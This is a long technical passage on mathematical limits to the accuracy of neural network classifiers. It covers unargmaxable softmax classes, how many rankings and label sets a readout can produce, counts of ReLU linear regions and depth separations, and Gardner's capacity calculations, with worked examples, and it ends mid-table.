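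With biases, a single activation is enough for every class to win, for example when class j has weight 2j and bias −j². Without biases, only two classes can win with a single activation. The class with the largest weight wins when the activation is positive, and the class with the smallest weight wins when it is negative.

Other placements of the rows can leave a class without a cell. Suppose four classes have the rows (3, 0), (0, 3), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and no biases. The fourth row is the average of the other three, so the fourth logit is always the average of the other three logits. At the hidden state (4, 1), for instance, the logits are 12, 3, 0 and 5. An average cannot exceed the largest of its terms, so the fourth logit is never the single largest.

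The same happens to any class whose row lies inside the convex hull of the other rows (the smallest convex set that contains them), because its logit is a weighted average of other logits. Conversely, if a row is a corner of the convex hull of all the rows, it extends further than every other row in some direction, and a hidden state in that direction makes its class win. Without biases, the accuracy ceiling for single-label classification is therefore the share of inputs whose correct class is such a corner.

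Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) call these classes unargmaxable in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*. They credit Demeter and colleagues (2020) with showing that language models without biases can have such classes, and note that Cover studied the same problem in 1967.

A bias can give such a class a cell. In the example, a bias of 1 on the fourth class makes it win at the hidden state (0, 0), where the other logits are zero. We can treat each class's bias as an extra coordinate of its row, which the readout multiplies by a constant 1. Because this multiplier is positive, only directions that point toward larger biases count, so a class can win exactly when its extended row is a corner on the upper side of the convex hull of the extended rows.

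*Single-Nodal Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in NLP Models* (2026) uses this condition to bound how many classes a readout can recognize from a few of its inputs. When a language model's trained 64-class readout received only one activation of the hidden state at a time, the number of classes it recognized was very close to the bound.

In high dimensions, computing a convex hull is impractical. Grivas and colleagues instead begin with a quick search. It starts at the class's own row and, as long as another class wins there, reflects the hidden state across the boundary where the two classes tie. For most classes, this soon finds a hidden state at which the class wins. Only for a class t that the search leaves undecided do they run a linear program, a slower but exact method for finding a point that satisfies many linear inequalities. The program looks for a hidden state h such that, for every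 other class i,

(wᵢ − wₜ) · h + (bᵢ − bₜ) < 0.

Class t can win exactly when some point satisfies all the inequalities. The program also finds the largest ball that fits inside the cell, within a box that limits every activation to between −100 and 100. This limit matters for readouts with biases, because some of their cells may lie further out than any hidden state the network produces.

Unargmaxable classes, which no hidden state can give the largest logit, should be rare when the hidden state has hundreds of activations. Suppose the readout matrix has 50,000 rows of length 1 that point in random directions in 512 dimensions. A hidden state equal to one of the rows gives that row's class a logit of 1. The largest of the other logits is typically about √(2 ln 50,000 / 512), or 0.21, so nearly every class has the largest logit by a wide margin when the hidden state equals its row. Trained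 rows are not random, but Grivas and colleagues also found few unargmaxable tokens in real models.

### Rankings and pairwise comparisons

Ranking all the classes requires many more cells. With v classes, each pair of logits ties on a hyperplane, and these v(v − 1)/2 hyperplanes cut the hidden space into one cell for each ranking the readout can produce. As in the earlier example with three classes, the hyperplanes are not in general position, because some ties imply others.

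The braid arrangement divides the v-dimensional space of logits into v! cells, one for each ranking of the classes. A readout with d activations can only produce logit vectors in a flat of at most d dimensions, so it can produce a ranking only if this flat passes through that ranking's cell. Grivas and colleagues illustrate this with a readout that has four classes, two activations and no biases, and can produce 12 of the 24 rankings. If the flat misses the cells of all six rankings that put a certain class first, that class is unargmaxable.

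Let Q(v, d) be the number of rankings that v classes allow when the rows have no coincidences beyond those just described. It can be computed by adding one class at a time. The new class brings v − 1 new hyperplanes, one for its tie with each old class. On any one of these, the old hyperplanes separate the rankings of the v − 1 old classes in a space of d − 1 dimensions, which makes Q(v − 1, d − 1) pieces. The other new hyperplanes add no further pieces, because wherever the new class ties with two old classes, those two also tie with each other, and an old hyperplane already passes through. Each piece cuts one cell in two, so

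Q(v, d) = Q(v − 1, d) + (v − 1) × Q(v − 1, d − 1).

Without biases, the starting values are Q(1, d) = 1 and, for two or more classes, Q(v, 1) = 2, since a single activation can produce only one ranking and its reverse. With two activations, three classes can be ranked in Q(3, 2) = 2 + 2 × 2 = 6 ways, which is every possible ranking, and four classes can be ranked in Q(4, 2) = 6 + 3 × 2 = 12 ways.

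| Classes | Rankings from two activations | Rankings from three activations | All rankings (v!) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 12 | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 20 | 72 | 120 |
| 6 | 30 | 172 | 720 |
| 7 | 42 | 352 | 5,040 |

A fixed readout from three activations can produce at most 352 of the 5,040 possible rankings of seven items. If all rankings are equally likely, it can therefore get at most 7.0% exactly right. With d activations and v items, all v! rankings become possible once d reaches v − 1.

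Language models can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible rankings of their tokens. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) calculate that a readout with 32,000 tokens and 400 activations can produce about 4.4 × 10^2608 rankings, out of about 10^130,271 possible. Any given model therefore almost certainly cannot produce a ranking chosen at random. Finlayson and colleagues use this to identify models, because one model can almost never produce another model's complete ranking of the vocabulary.

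With biases, the same recurrence starts from Q(v, 0) = 1, because a readout with no activations still ranks the classes by their biases. Four classes and two activations then allow 18 rankings. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) uses this version to count how many ways objects can be ordered by their distance from a reference point. It shows that, for large v and fixed d, the count is between one and two times v^(2d)/(2^d × d!). Ordering by distance is a special case of a readout with biases. The squared distance between a hidden state h and a point p is |h|² − 2p · h + |p|², and |h|² is the same for all points. A readout with rows 2p and biases −|p|² therefore ranks the points from nearest to furthest.

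Good and Tideman solved this version in 1977 in a study of voting, where voters and candidates are points in a space of political issues and each voter prefers nearer candidates. *Permutations of point sets in $\mathbb{R}^d$* (2021) explains that the boundary between preferring candidate A and preferring candidate B is the perpendicular bisector of the segment joining their points. For v candidates and d issues, the maximum number of rankings is the sum of Stirling numbers s(v, v) + s(v, v − 1) + … + s(v, v − d), where s(v, c) is the number of permutations of v objects with exactly c cycles. For four candidates and two issues, the sum is 1 + 6 + 11 = 18.

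Most applications use only the top of a ranking. A recommender system, for example, may score items by the dot product of a user's vector with each item's vector and show the user the K highest-scoring items. *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems* (Ohsaka and Togashi, 2023) proves that n items in d dimensions allow at most n^min(K, 2d) different ordered lists of length K. This bound can rule out lists only when K exceeds 2d, because otherwise it equals n^K, which is at least the number of possible lists.

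In practice, even shorter lists can be impossible. Finlayson and colleagues drew random readouts with 10,000 tokens and 100 activations and tested random ordered lists of k tokens. The readouts could produce most of the lists at k = 9 but few at k = 16. By the recurrence, such a readout can produce about 10^606 full rankings, more than the number of ordered lists of k tokens for k up to about 150. The count gives a loose bound here because huge numbers of full rankings share the same first few tokens.

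### Small sets of labels

A photograph may contain only a few of the thousands of known objects, and a sentence may have only a few plausible next words. The correct output in such tasks is a small set of labels, so the readout doesn't need a cell for each of the 2^n combinations of n labels. About 2k activations are enough for a linear readout to produce every set of at most k labels, however large n is.

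The construction places the rows on the moment curve. Each label j gets a different positive number tⱼ, and its row is (tⱼ, tⱼ², …, tⱼ^(2k)). The entries of a hidden state are then the coefficients of a polynomial of degree at most 2k with no constant term, and the logit of label j is the polynomial's value at tⱼ. To select a set S of k labels, we need a polynomial that takes its highest value at the labels in S and lower values at all others. The negative of the product of (t − tₛ)² over all s in S has this property, because it is zero at the labels in S and negative at the others. Its degree is 2k, and dropping its constant term shifts all logits equally, so their order stays the same.

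With six labels at t = 1, 2, …, 6 and S = {2, 5}, for example, the product is

(t − 2)²(t − 5)² = t⁴ − 14t³ + 69t² − 140t + 100.

The hidden state is therefore (140, −69, 14, −1), and the six logits are 84, 100, 96, 96, 100 and 84, so labels 2 and 5 tie for the highest. Adding more labels requires no further activations, because the polynomial is positive at every value of t except 2 and 5.

For separate yes/no labels, the readout also needs a threshold, which is between 96 and 100 in this example and differs for other sets. One extra activation, with the same weight in every row, can supply it, for a total of 2k + 1. Alternatively, every label can have a bias of −1. Dividing the hidden state by 98 then makes only labels 2 and 5 positive, so 2k activations are enough. Smaller sets work the same way, with fewer factors in the product.

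The convex hull of points on the moment curve is called a cyclic polytope. A set of rows can share the highest logit, with all other logits lower, exactly when these rows are the corners of one face of the hull. A polytope is k-neighborly if every set of at most k corners forms a face. In three dimensions, only tetrahedra have an edge between every two corners, but in four dimensions, every cyclic polytope does, no matter how many corners it has. This is the case k = 2 of the construction above.

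Zucchet and colleagues use these facts to find the smallest hidden state that lets an output head represent every set of k equally likely next tokens. They prove that 2k activations are necessary and sufficient, provided that the vocabulary has at least 2k + 2 tokens and more tokens than activations. The head represents a set if the tokens in that set share the highest logit. Scaling up all the logits then brings the probability of each token in the set as close to 1/k as desired.

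Fewer activations are not enough because of Radon's theorem, which states that any d + 2 points in d dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls meet. When d + 2 rows of the readout are split this way, the smaller group has at most (d + 2)/2 members, so at most k if d is less than 2k. If the tokens in this group shared the highest logit and all other tokens had lower ones, the hidden state's dot product with a point where the hulls meet would have to equal the highest logit, because the point is a weighted average of rows in the smaller group. But the same dot product would also have to be lower, because the point is also a weighted average of rows in the larger group.

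*Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck* (Grivas, Vergari and Lopez, 2024) reaches a similar result for yes/no labels and readouts without biases. It considers readouts in which any d rows, kept in order, form a matrix with a nonzero determinant, and all these determinants have the same sign. Rows on the moment curve with an added constant are one example. Such a readout can produce exactly those label combinations that switch between "yes" and "no" at most d − 1 times from the first label to the last. A set of k "yes" labels causes at most 2k switches, one before and one after each label. With d = 2k + 1, the readout can therefore produce every combination with at most k "yes" labels.

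The result agrees with the count of cells. The first label and the places where the labels switch determine a combination of n labels, so the number of combinations with at most d − 1 switches is 2 × [C(n − 1, 0) + … + C(n − 1, d − 1)]. This is also the number of cells of a central arrangement in general position. The construction therefore has the same number of cells as any other readout in general position, but its cells correspond to the combinations with few switches, which include all the small sets.

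For an actual output layer, Grivas and colleagues replace powers of t with sines and cosines. Label j gets an angle tⱼ on a circle, and its row contains a constant followed by cos tⱼ, sin tⱼ, cos 2tⱼ, sin 2tⱼ and so on up to cos ktⱼ and sin ktⱼ, with suitable scaling. In MIMIC-III, one of their datasets, each hospital record has at most 80 of 8,921 possible medical codes. With k = 80, a layer with 161 activations can produce every set of up to 80 codes, although it can produce only a tiny fraction of the 2^8921 combinations. If the network can produce the right hidden states, the upper bound on exact-match accuracy for such data is 100%.

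A language model may also need to assign unequal probabilities to its most likely tokens. In *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, Basri and Jacobs (2026) study how many of the top probabilities an output layer can get right when the hidden state has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens. They show that even a layer with random weights can produce accurate probabilities for a rather large number of top tokens. They also prove upper bounds on the number of probabilities that any trained layer can specify.

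### How thin the cells can be

The counts include every cell, no matter how thin. With 50,000 classes evenly spaced on a circle, each class has the largest logit in a wedge only 0.0072 degrees wide. In the middle of that wedge, its logit exceeds those of its two neighbors by about eight billionths of the hidden state's length. Rounding errors or small variations between inputs could easily change which class has the largest logit.

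Cells for larger sets can be much thinner. In the example with six labels on the moment curve, the hidden state for {2, 5} has length about 157. Moving it by 0.011 in the wrong direction, an error of one part in 15,000, makes label 4 tie with label 5, so the readout no longer singles out {2, 5}.

The sines and cosines have the same problem. Suppose 1,000 labels are evenly spaced around the circle and the correct set consists of labels 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. A product of squared sines, which plays the same role as the product of squares above, gives these five labels the highest logit. But label 4's logit is lower by only about 2 × 10⁻²² of the gap between the highest and lowest logits. Standard double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so a computer would not reliably distinguish label 4 from the correct labels. No other hidden state does much better with five sine and cosine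 frequencies, because the output has to switch between correct and incorrect labels ten times within a hundredth of the circle.

For this reason, Grivas and colleagues also define a stricter kind of reachability. A label combination is ε-argmaxable if some hidden state still produces it after any disturbance of length up to ε, which requires the cell to contain a ball of radius ε. A cone widens away from the origin, so the radius is meaningful only if the hidden state's size is limited. Their test restricts each activation to between −10,000 and 10,000. The solver cannot detect balls with a radius much below 10⁻⁸, so it may miss some cells.

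Widening the region of hidden states that produces each output requires more activations or fewer outputs. Zucchet and colleagues consider sets of k tokens from a vocabulary of V, with readout rows and hidden states of norm about 1. They show that with random rows and on the order of k·log(V/k) activations, every set has a hidden state that scores its tokens above all others by a margin of order 1/√k.

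## How finely the hidden units divide the inputs

So far, the hidden state could take any value, and only the readout limited accuracy. In a network, however, the hidden units may map inputs with different correct answers to the same hidden state, and no readout can then distinguish those inputs. The resulting loss of accuracy depends on the kind of unit and on how many cells the units' hyperplanes divide the input space into.

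### On/off units

Suppose each hidden unit outputs 1 on one side of its hyperplane and 0 on the other. The readout must then assign the same class to all inputs in a cell, and accuracy is highest when that class is the most common one in the cell. Accuracy is therefore at most the sum, over all cells, of the probability that an input lies in the cell and belongs to the cell's most common class.

Take two input variables and three units. Unit a is on when x₁ > 0, unit b when x₂ > 0, and unit c when x₁ + x₂ > 1. No input turns on c alone, because two numbers that are not positive cannot add up to more than 1. That leaves seven cells. Suppose the inputs fall into them as follows, in percent of all inputs:

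| Units on | "Plus" | "Minus" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 18 |
| a | 12 | 3 |
| b | 11 | 4 |
| a, b | 3 | 7 |
| a, c | 14 | 1 |
| b, c | 12 | 3 |
| a, b, c | 9 | 1 |

The larger numbers in each row add up to 83, so the ceiling is 83%.

No linear readout can reach the 83% ceiling here. The first four rows have the hidden states (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0), which are the corners of a square, and their majority labels are "minus", "plus", "plus" and "minus". This labeling, known as the XOR pattern, is one of the two that no linear readout can produce on a square. The readout must therefore go against the majority in at least one of these four cells. It loses the least accuracy, 4 points, by doing so in the cell with a and b on. The rule "plus if any unit is on" goes against the majority only in that cell, so the best accuracy is 79%. If the two numbers in that cell's row were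 swapped, the ceiling would still be 83%, and the same rule would reach it.

A linear readout attains the ceiling when it can separate the activation patterns by their majority labels. It can do so for 72 of the 128 possible labelings of these seven patterns. Cover's formula gives 84 for seven hidden states in general position and four weights, but these patterns are corners of a cube, and four corners of a cube often lie in one plane. With a single input variable, the readout can give every interval any label, because each unit adds a step at its own switching point and the weights set the heights of the steps.

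A lookup table with one entry per activation pattern always attains the ceiling. Wang and Scott (2021), in *VC Dimension of Partially Quantized Neural Networks in the Overparametrized Regime*, study classifiers that replace the table with further layers. These layers can only assign one label to each cell, however many weights they have. On 121 standard datasets, these networks matched the accuracy of two kinds of network without on/off units, so the restriction need not reduce accuracy much in practice.

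### Giving K classes different codes

If on/off hidden units divide the inputs into R cells, a readout of those units can predict at most R different classes, so its accuracy on K equally likely classes is at most R/K. Twenty lines divide the plane into at most 211 cells, so a network with two inputs and 20 on/off units can reach at most 20.6% accuracy on 1,024 equally likely classes. With 20 inputs, the same number of units could form more than a million cells.

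*Fundamental limits of distributed multiclass classification from simple binary decisions* (Papageorgiou, Nomula and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many hyperplanes are needed to tell K classes apart when each class is a single point drawn from a Gaussian distribution. A point's code records which side of each hyperplane it lies on, and every class needs a different code. N hyperplanes give at most 2^N codes, so N must be at least log₂ K, which is 10 for 1,024 classes.

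In high dimensions, random hyperplanes through the origin need only about twice as many. Two random points then lie almost at right angles as seen from the origin, so a random hyperplane separates them with probability close to 1/2. They agree on all N signs with probability of about 2^(−N). There are about K²/2 pairs, so the probability that any two classes share a code is at most about K²/2^(N+1). To keep it below δ, it is enough to have

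N = 2 log₂ K + log₂(1/δ),

which is 27 hyperplanes for 1,024 classes and δ = 1%. Papageorgiou and colleagues also prove that random hyperplanes cannot manage with many fewer: the saving is at most 4, whatever the dimension. "High" here means a dimension well above log K. In their simulations with 32 classes, the error rates came close to the estimate at 16 to 32 dimensions.

In a fixed dimension d, the number of hyperplanes must instead grow at least in proportion to K^(1/d), even with the best placement. In the plane, 44 lines make at most 991 cells, so 1,024 classes need at least 45 lines. Random lines through the origin do far worse, because some pairs of points lie in almost the same direction. Among 1,024 random points, the closest two are typically about 2π/K² apart in angle, and only about one random line in 500,000 separates them.

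Once the codes differ, a linear readout can separate all the classes. If the units output 1 and −1, each row of the readout can be the code of its class. Each class's logit is then the number of signs on which its code agrees with the input's code minus the number on which they disagree, which is largest for the input's own class. XOR patterns are not a problem because each class has only one code.

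Noise in the inputs flips some signs, and the same readout picks the class with the closest code. Papageorgiou and colleagues find that 167 hyperplanes at right angles to one another are enough to keep the error rate below 1% for 1,024 classes when the noise is as large as the spread of the class points. When the noise is a third as large, 53 are enough.

### ReLU units

With ReLU units, the hidden state can vary within a cell. But the same units are on throughout the cell, so each activation and the readout's sum are linear functions of the input plus a constant there. A two-class readout can therefore place at most one flat boundary in each cell. This gives a weaker upper bound, which is the accuracy reached by choosing the best single flat boundary separately for each cell.

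The readout's freedom to place that boundary depends on how many units are on. Suppose the three units in the example output max(0, x₁), max(0, x₂) and max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). Where all are off, the hidden state is a single point, and the readout gives one answer, as with on/off units. Where only a is on, the hidden state moves along a line as x₁ changes, so any boundary must be parallel to a's hyperplane. Where only b is on, the same holds for x₂ and b's hyperplane. In the four cells with two or more units on, the hidden state covers part of a plane, and the boundary can run in any direction. Hinz and van de Geer (2020), in *A Framework for the construction of upper bounds*, use such counts of points, lines and planes to bound how many further cells later layers can create.

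The ceiling is often loose because the readout uses the same weights in every cell. In the example, three weights and a bias fix the boundaries in all seven cells, and the readout still cannot produce some XOR patterns. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are positive and their sum is below 1. If the readout outputs "minus" where all units are off, and "plus" at (x₁, −1) and (−1, x₂), then its bias is negative and the contributions of a and b are each large enough to outweigh it. Both contributions are present at (x₁, x₂), so the readout must output "plus" there too, although the XOR pattern requires "minus".

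A boundary with more pieces is not necessarily more accurate. Piwek, Klukowski and Hu (*Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers*, 2023) trained networks on a difficult two-dimensional task with 300 training points per class. Ordinary training produced a boundary with 491 flat pieces and a test accuracy of 99.65%. Adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered inputs, produced a boundary with 254 pieces and a test accuracy of 100%.

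### Alternating labels on a line

A task can require more boundaries than the units can provide. In the simplest case, there is a single input variable x, and the inputs are n points on a line, labeled alternately "minus" and "plus".

Each of k ReLU units switches on or off at one value of x, at most. The readout's sum is therefore a continuous function made of at most k + 1 straight pieces. Each piece crosses zero at most once, so there are at most k + 1 crossings, which divide the line into at most k + 2 intervals of constant sign. In an interval with p points, the labels alternate but the answer does not, so at most (p + 1)/2 answers are right. Adding up the intervals gives at most (n + k + 2)/2 right answers, and accuracy is at most

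1/2 + (k + 2)/(2n).

With 8 units and 100 points, this is 55%.

A network can attain this. For example, suppose the points are at x = 1, 2, …, 100, with "plus" at the even numbers. One unit computes max(0, 4 − x) and has weight −2. The other seven compute max(0, x − t) for t = 11/6, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, with weights −3, 2, 2, −2, 2, −2 and 2 in that order. The readout has a bias of 5. The sum crosses zero at 1.5, 2.5, and so on up to 9.5. The readout classifies the first nine points correctly and outputs "plus" for the remaining 91, of which 46 are even, so it gets 55 points right.

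The same kind of zigzag works for any k of 3 or more, as long as there are at least k + 2 points. If the formula gives a fraction, the number of right answers is rounded down. With one or two units, there is at least one piece where the sum cannot cross zero, so there is one interval fewer. A single unit, for example, is off on one side of its switching point, so the sum is constant there. On/off units also give one interval fewer, because their sum can change sign only at a switching point. Eight on/off units get at most 54 of the 100 points right.

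The ceiling also holds with many input variables if the points lie on a straight line, because the line either lies in each unit's hyperplane or meets it at most once.

The argument comes from *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (Telgarsky, 2015), which has less exact constants. Telgarsky allows jumps between pieces, so t pieces can make up to 2t intervals. At least n − 4t of the n points lie in intervals with three or more points, and at least a third of those points are misclassified. For nine pieces and 100 points, this gives a ceiling of 78.7%. *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) compares the number of intervals of the classifier with that of the target. With 10 intervals for the classifier and 100 for the target, the ceiling is 60%. This is weaker than the 55% ceiling because the bound counts only the target intervals on which the classifier is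 wrong throughout.

### How depth multiplies the pieces

Adding a layer can multiply the number of linear pieces, rather than just adding to it as extra units in one layer do. Telgarsky shows this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0 as x goes from 1/2 to 1. Three ReLU units in two layers can compute it. The function maps each half of the interval onto the whole interval, so any zigzag that later layers compute appears twice, the second time as a mirror image. Each time the network applies the function again, the number of pieces therefore doubles.

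Ten folds produce 1,024 pieces. The output alternates between 0 and 1 at the points 0, 1/1,024, 2/1,024 and so on, so 30 units in 20 layers perfectly classify 1,024 points with alternating labels. A network with one hidden layer needs at least 1,022 units to do the same.

The hidden state after each fold is a single activation, so we can calculate exactly how accurate a linear probe can be. The best probe reaches 62.5% accuracy after eight folds, 75% after nine and 100% after ten. The input already contains all the information about the label, but a linear probe can read it perfectly only after the last fold.

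For hidden layers with n₁, n₂, …, n_L ReLU units, the number of pieces along a line is at most

(n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) × … × (n_L + 1),

because each unit in a layer can cut each existing piece at most once. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, prove this for any straight segment in the input space, with a corresponding formula for units that have more than one breakpoint. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, show that for one input variable, some network attains the product whenever every layer has at least three units.

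If there are M pieces, the ceiling for n alternating points becomes 1/2 + (M + 1)/(2n). It loosens quickly when the same 12 units are spread over more layers:

| Hidden layers | Most pieces | Ceiling, 100 points | Ceiling, 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of 12 | 13 | 57% | 50.7% |
| 2 layers of 6 | 49 | 75% | 52.5% |
| 3 layers of 4 | 125 | 100% | 56.3% |
| 4 layers of 3 | 256 | 100% | 62.8% |

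Telgarsky's 2016 paper extends the separation to a broad class of units. For every k, there is a network with on the order of k³ layers and a fixed number of units per layer that a network with at most k layers cannot approximate unless it has on the order of 2^k units. The survey *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) compares this with a classical result that removing layers from a logic circuit can also make the required size grow exponentially.

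Alternating labels are especially hard for shallow networks, but random labels also limit the accuracy of deep ones. Telgarsky proves that when the number of points is large enough relative to the number of weights and layers, most random labelings are ones where no choice of weights gets more than 75% of the labels right. For a network with 1,000 weights and 100 ReLU units in two layers, about 502,000 points are enough.

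Depth does not always increase the number of cells in the whole input space. If there are at least as many input variables as hidden units, a single layer can realise every activation pattern, which a deeper network with the same number of units cannot do. Four units in one layer can form 16 cells, but Serra and colleagues' bound allows at most 11 for two layers of two. For example, when both first-layer units are off, the second layer receives a constant input and cannot divide that cell further.

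### How many pieces networks use

Most networks have far fewer pieces than the maximum. *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* (2025) analyzes random networks with one input. Each unit in the first layer adds exactly one breakpoint, and each later unit adds one on average. When the layers are wide, almost all of these breakpoints remain in the output, so the typical number of pieces grows with the total number of units, as in a network with one hidden layer, rather than with the product of the widths. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion for lines through higher-dimensional input spaces, and suggests that it still holds during training if the gradients and biases stay well behaved.

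Training can also fail to find the pieces required for a task. Qi and colleagues trained networks with three equal hidden layers to reproduce zigzag functions of one variable. By the product bound, a function with 4 pieces requires at least 2 units, but training first succeeded with 108. For 16 pieces, the bound was 5 units, and training first succeeded with 144. For 24 and 32 pieces, training never succeeded, even with 192 units.

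In another experiment, they trained networks with three layers of 32 units on randomly labeled points in a square. Before training, the networks divided the square into about 1,150 regions. After 10,000 passes through the data, networks trained on 500 points had about 3,900 regions. Those trained on 10,000 points had only 68 and failed to form a useful decision boundary. The architecture allowed the same maximum number of regions in both cases. The loss of regions may be a symptom of the failed training rather than its cause, but either way, the maximum was a poor guide to what the trained networks could do.

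The number of regions can still help compare similar networks. Serra and colleagues counted the regions of small networks with 22 units split between two hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits. Networks with more regions tended to make fewer errors, provided neither layer was very small. When one layer was too small, the network could have many regions and still be inaccurate.

### The difficulty of counting regions

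On a fixed dataset, the accuracy ceiling for on/off units is easy to compute. It is the share of inputs that belong to the most common class among inputs with the same activation pattern. But an input whose pattern is unique always counts as correct. In a large network, nearly every input may have its own pattern, so the ceiling may be close to 100% even if new inputs with the same patterns often belong to other classes.

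Counting every cell, including those that contain no data, is much harder. The count also depends on how a region is defined. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) lists six definitions from the literature. Some count activation patterns, while others count the pieces on which the network's output is linear. For one network with two inputs and six hidden units, the counts range from 3 to 7. The relevant count for on/off units is the number of activation patterns. A ReLU readout can have fewer linear pieces than activation patterns, because its output may follow the same linear function on both sides of a unit's boundary.

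Counting the regions of a network with one hidden layer exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions, so a fast method could also be used to quickly count the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible. The proof assigns a ReLU unit to each hyperplane of a central arrangement and adds up the units' outputs. If the units face in suitable directions, the sum has a different slope in every cell, so counting the network's regions also counts the cells, and counting the cells was already known to be #P-hard. It is not known whether a fast method could approximate the number of regions.

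With two hidden layers, it is already NP-hard to tell whether the output has one linear piece or several. Stargalla and colleagues turn a logical formula into a network whose output is zero everywhere except for a small bump for each assignment of true and false that satisfies the formula. Checking for a second piece would therefore determine whether the formula can be satisfied. With three or more hidden layers and n inputs, even estimating the number of pieces to within a factor of 2^n is NP-hard.

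These are worst-case results, and counting the regions is feasible when the network or the number of inputs is small. Serra and colleagues used integer programming to count them for their 22-unit networks, and Qi and colleagues listed all regions in bounded parts of two- and three-dimensional input spaces. Small recurrent networks can also be analyzed region by region.

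## How close the ceilings come to the best achievable accuracy

The best linear readout may be much less accurate than a ceiling allows. Methods from statistical physics estimate the best accuracy for random hidden states with random labels when there are many dimensions, and an exact search finds it for a particular set of hidden states when there are few. Comparing either result with the ceiling shows the size of the gap.

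### Gardner's capacity

Cover's theorem gives the number of cells in weight space. In the late 1980s, the physicist Elisabeth Gardner calculated their size. *Statistical Physics of Feedforward Neural Networks* (Urbanczik, 2002) presents the two calculations together. For P random hidden states with random labels, let V be the share of all weight directions that label every state correctly. V is the size of the labeling's cell, or zero if the labeling has no cell.

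The average of V over all 2^P labelings is always 2^(−P), because the cells together fill the whole space. We can't find the capacity from this average. Above a load of 2, almost every labeling has V = 0, but the few others have cells large enough to keep the average at 2^(−P). Gardner needed the average of log V to describe a typical labeling.

The replica method calculates the average of log V indirectly. For a whole number n, V^n is the probability that n readouts with independent random weights, called "replicas", all label every state correctly. Its average is much easier to calculate than that of log V. Physicists then extend the resulting formula to values of n near zero, where V^n is approximately 1 + n log V. The method does not prove that this extension is valid.

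The answer depends on the overlap q, the cosine of the angle between two readouts that both fit the labels. The average of log V, per weight, is the minimum over q of an expression that behaves near q = 1 like

(1/2 − α/4)/(1 − q).

If α is below 2, the expression rises without limit as q approaches 1, so its minimum is at some q below 1 and the typical cell has a positive size. As α grows, the cell shrinks and the readouts inside it become more alike. Above α = 2, the expression falls without limit as q approaches 1, so the typical labeling has no cell. The capacity is therefore 2, as in Cover's count.

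### How a required margin lowers the capacity

Unlike a count of cells, Gardner's method can also require a margin. Suppose the activations are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, so that a hidden state has a length of about √d. Every state must now lie on the correct side of the boundary and at least a distance κ away from it. The capacity becomes

α(κ) = 1/M(κ),

where M(κ) is the average of (κ − t)² over a standard normal variable t, counting zero whenever t exceeds κ. With κ = 0, M is half the variance of t, or 1/2, and the capacity is 2 again.

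| Distance κ | Margin relative to length, d = 1,000 | Capacity α | States stored, d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.00 | 2,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.8% | 1.36 | 1,365 |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.96 | 961 |
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.52 | 520 |
| 2 | 6.3% | 0.20 | 200 |

A margin of 1.6% of a hidden state's length halves the capacity. If the margin is a fraction m of the length, then κ = m√d. Since M(κ) is always larger than κ², a readout can store fewer than 1/m² random states. With a 10% margin, it can store fewer than 100, regardless of the number of activations.

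Mathematicians have since proved this formula. *Another look at the Gardner problem* (Stojnic, 2013) gives a short proof using a comparison theorem by Gordon. The theorem replaces the P × d table of random activations with two random vectors, one with P entries and one with d. Each entry t of the first vector stands for a readout's sum on one state, with positive values on the correct side. If t is below κ, its shortfall is κ − t; otherwise its shortfall is zero. The second vector has length about √d, and if the vector of shortfalls is longer than that, no readout can give every state its margin. The squared length of the vector of shortfalls is about P × M(κ), so this happens when α × M(κ) exceeds 1. A second comparison proves that a suitable readout exists below this load.

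### The fewest errors beyond capacity

Above the capacity, some labels must be wrong, and the task is to find the weights with the fewest errors. Gardner and Bernard Derrida extended the volume calculation by giving each weight vector a penalty for every error, then raising the penalty until only the best vectors counted. The simplest version of their result has two steps. First choose x so that

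α × ∫₀ˣ t² φ(t) dt = 1,

where φ is the standard normal density. The share of errors is then 1 − Φ(x).

Gerl and Krey explain the two steps with a derivation in *Replica Symmetry Breaking and the Kuhn-Tucker Cavity Method*. They start with an optimal readout and add a random state to which it has not been fitted. The readout's sum t for that state is therefore a standard normal variable, with its sign chosen so that t is positive when the label is right. When t is positive, nothing needs to change. When t is between −x and 0, a small adjustment to the weights corrects the label and uses an amount of their freedom proportional to t². When t is below −x, the correction would use too much freedom, and it is better to leave the label wrong. The integral is the average amount used per state, and the equation states the condition that the corrections use up all the freedom that d weights provide.

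The integral equals Φ(x) − 1/2 − xφ(x). At α = 2 it must equal 1/2, so x is infinite and there are no errors. For an error rate of 20%, x is 0.842 and the integral is 0.0644, which corresponds to a load of 15.53, the value Gerl and Krey report. At α = 4 the integral must be 0.25, so x = 1.538 and the error rate is 6.2%. At α = 10 it must be 0.1, so x = 1.003 and the error rate is 15.8%. The error-ball ceiling allows error rates as low as 2.9% at α = 4 and 12.1% at α = 10.

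At high loads, Hebb's rule gives a higher floor than the earlier 1/2 + 1/α. It adds the hidden states labeled "plus", subtracts those labeled "minus", and uses the result as the weights. Each state's own term in the sum pushes the readout slightly toward that state's correct label, and the accuracy is Φ(1/√α). The table uses the higher of the two floors.

| Load α | Floor | Gardner–Derrida formula | Error-ball ceiling |
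|---|---|---|---|
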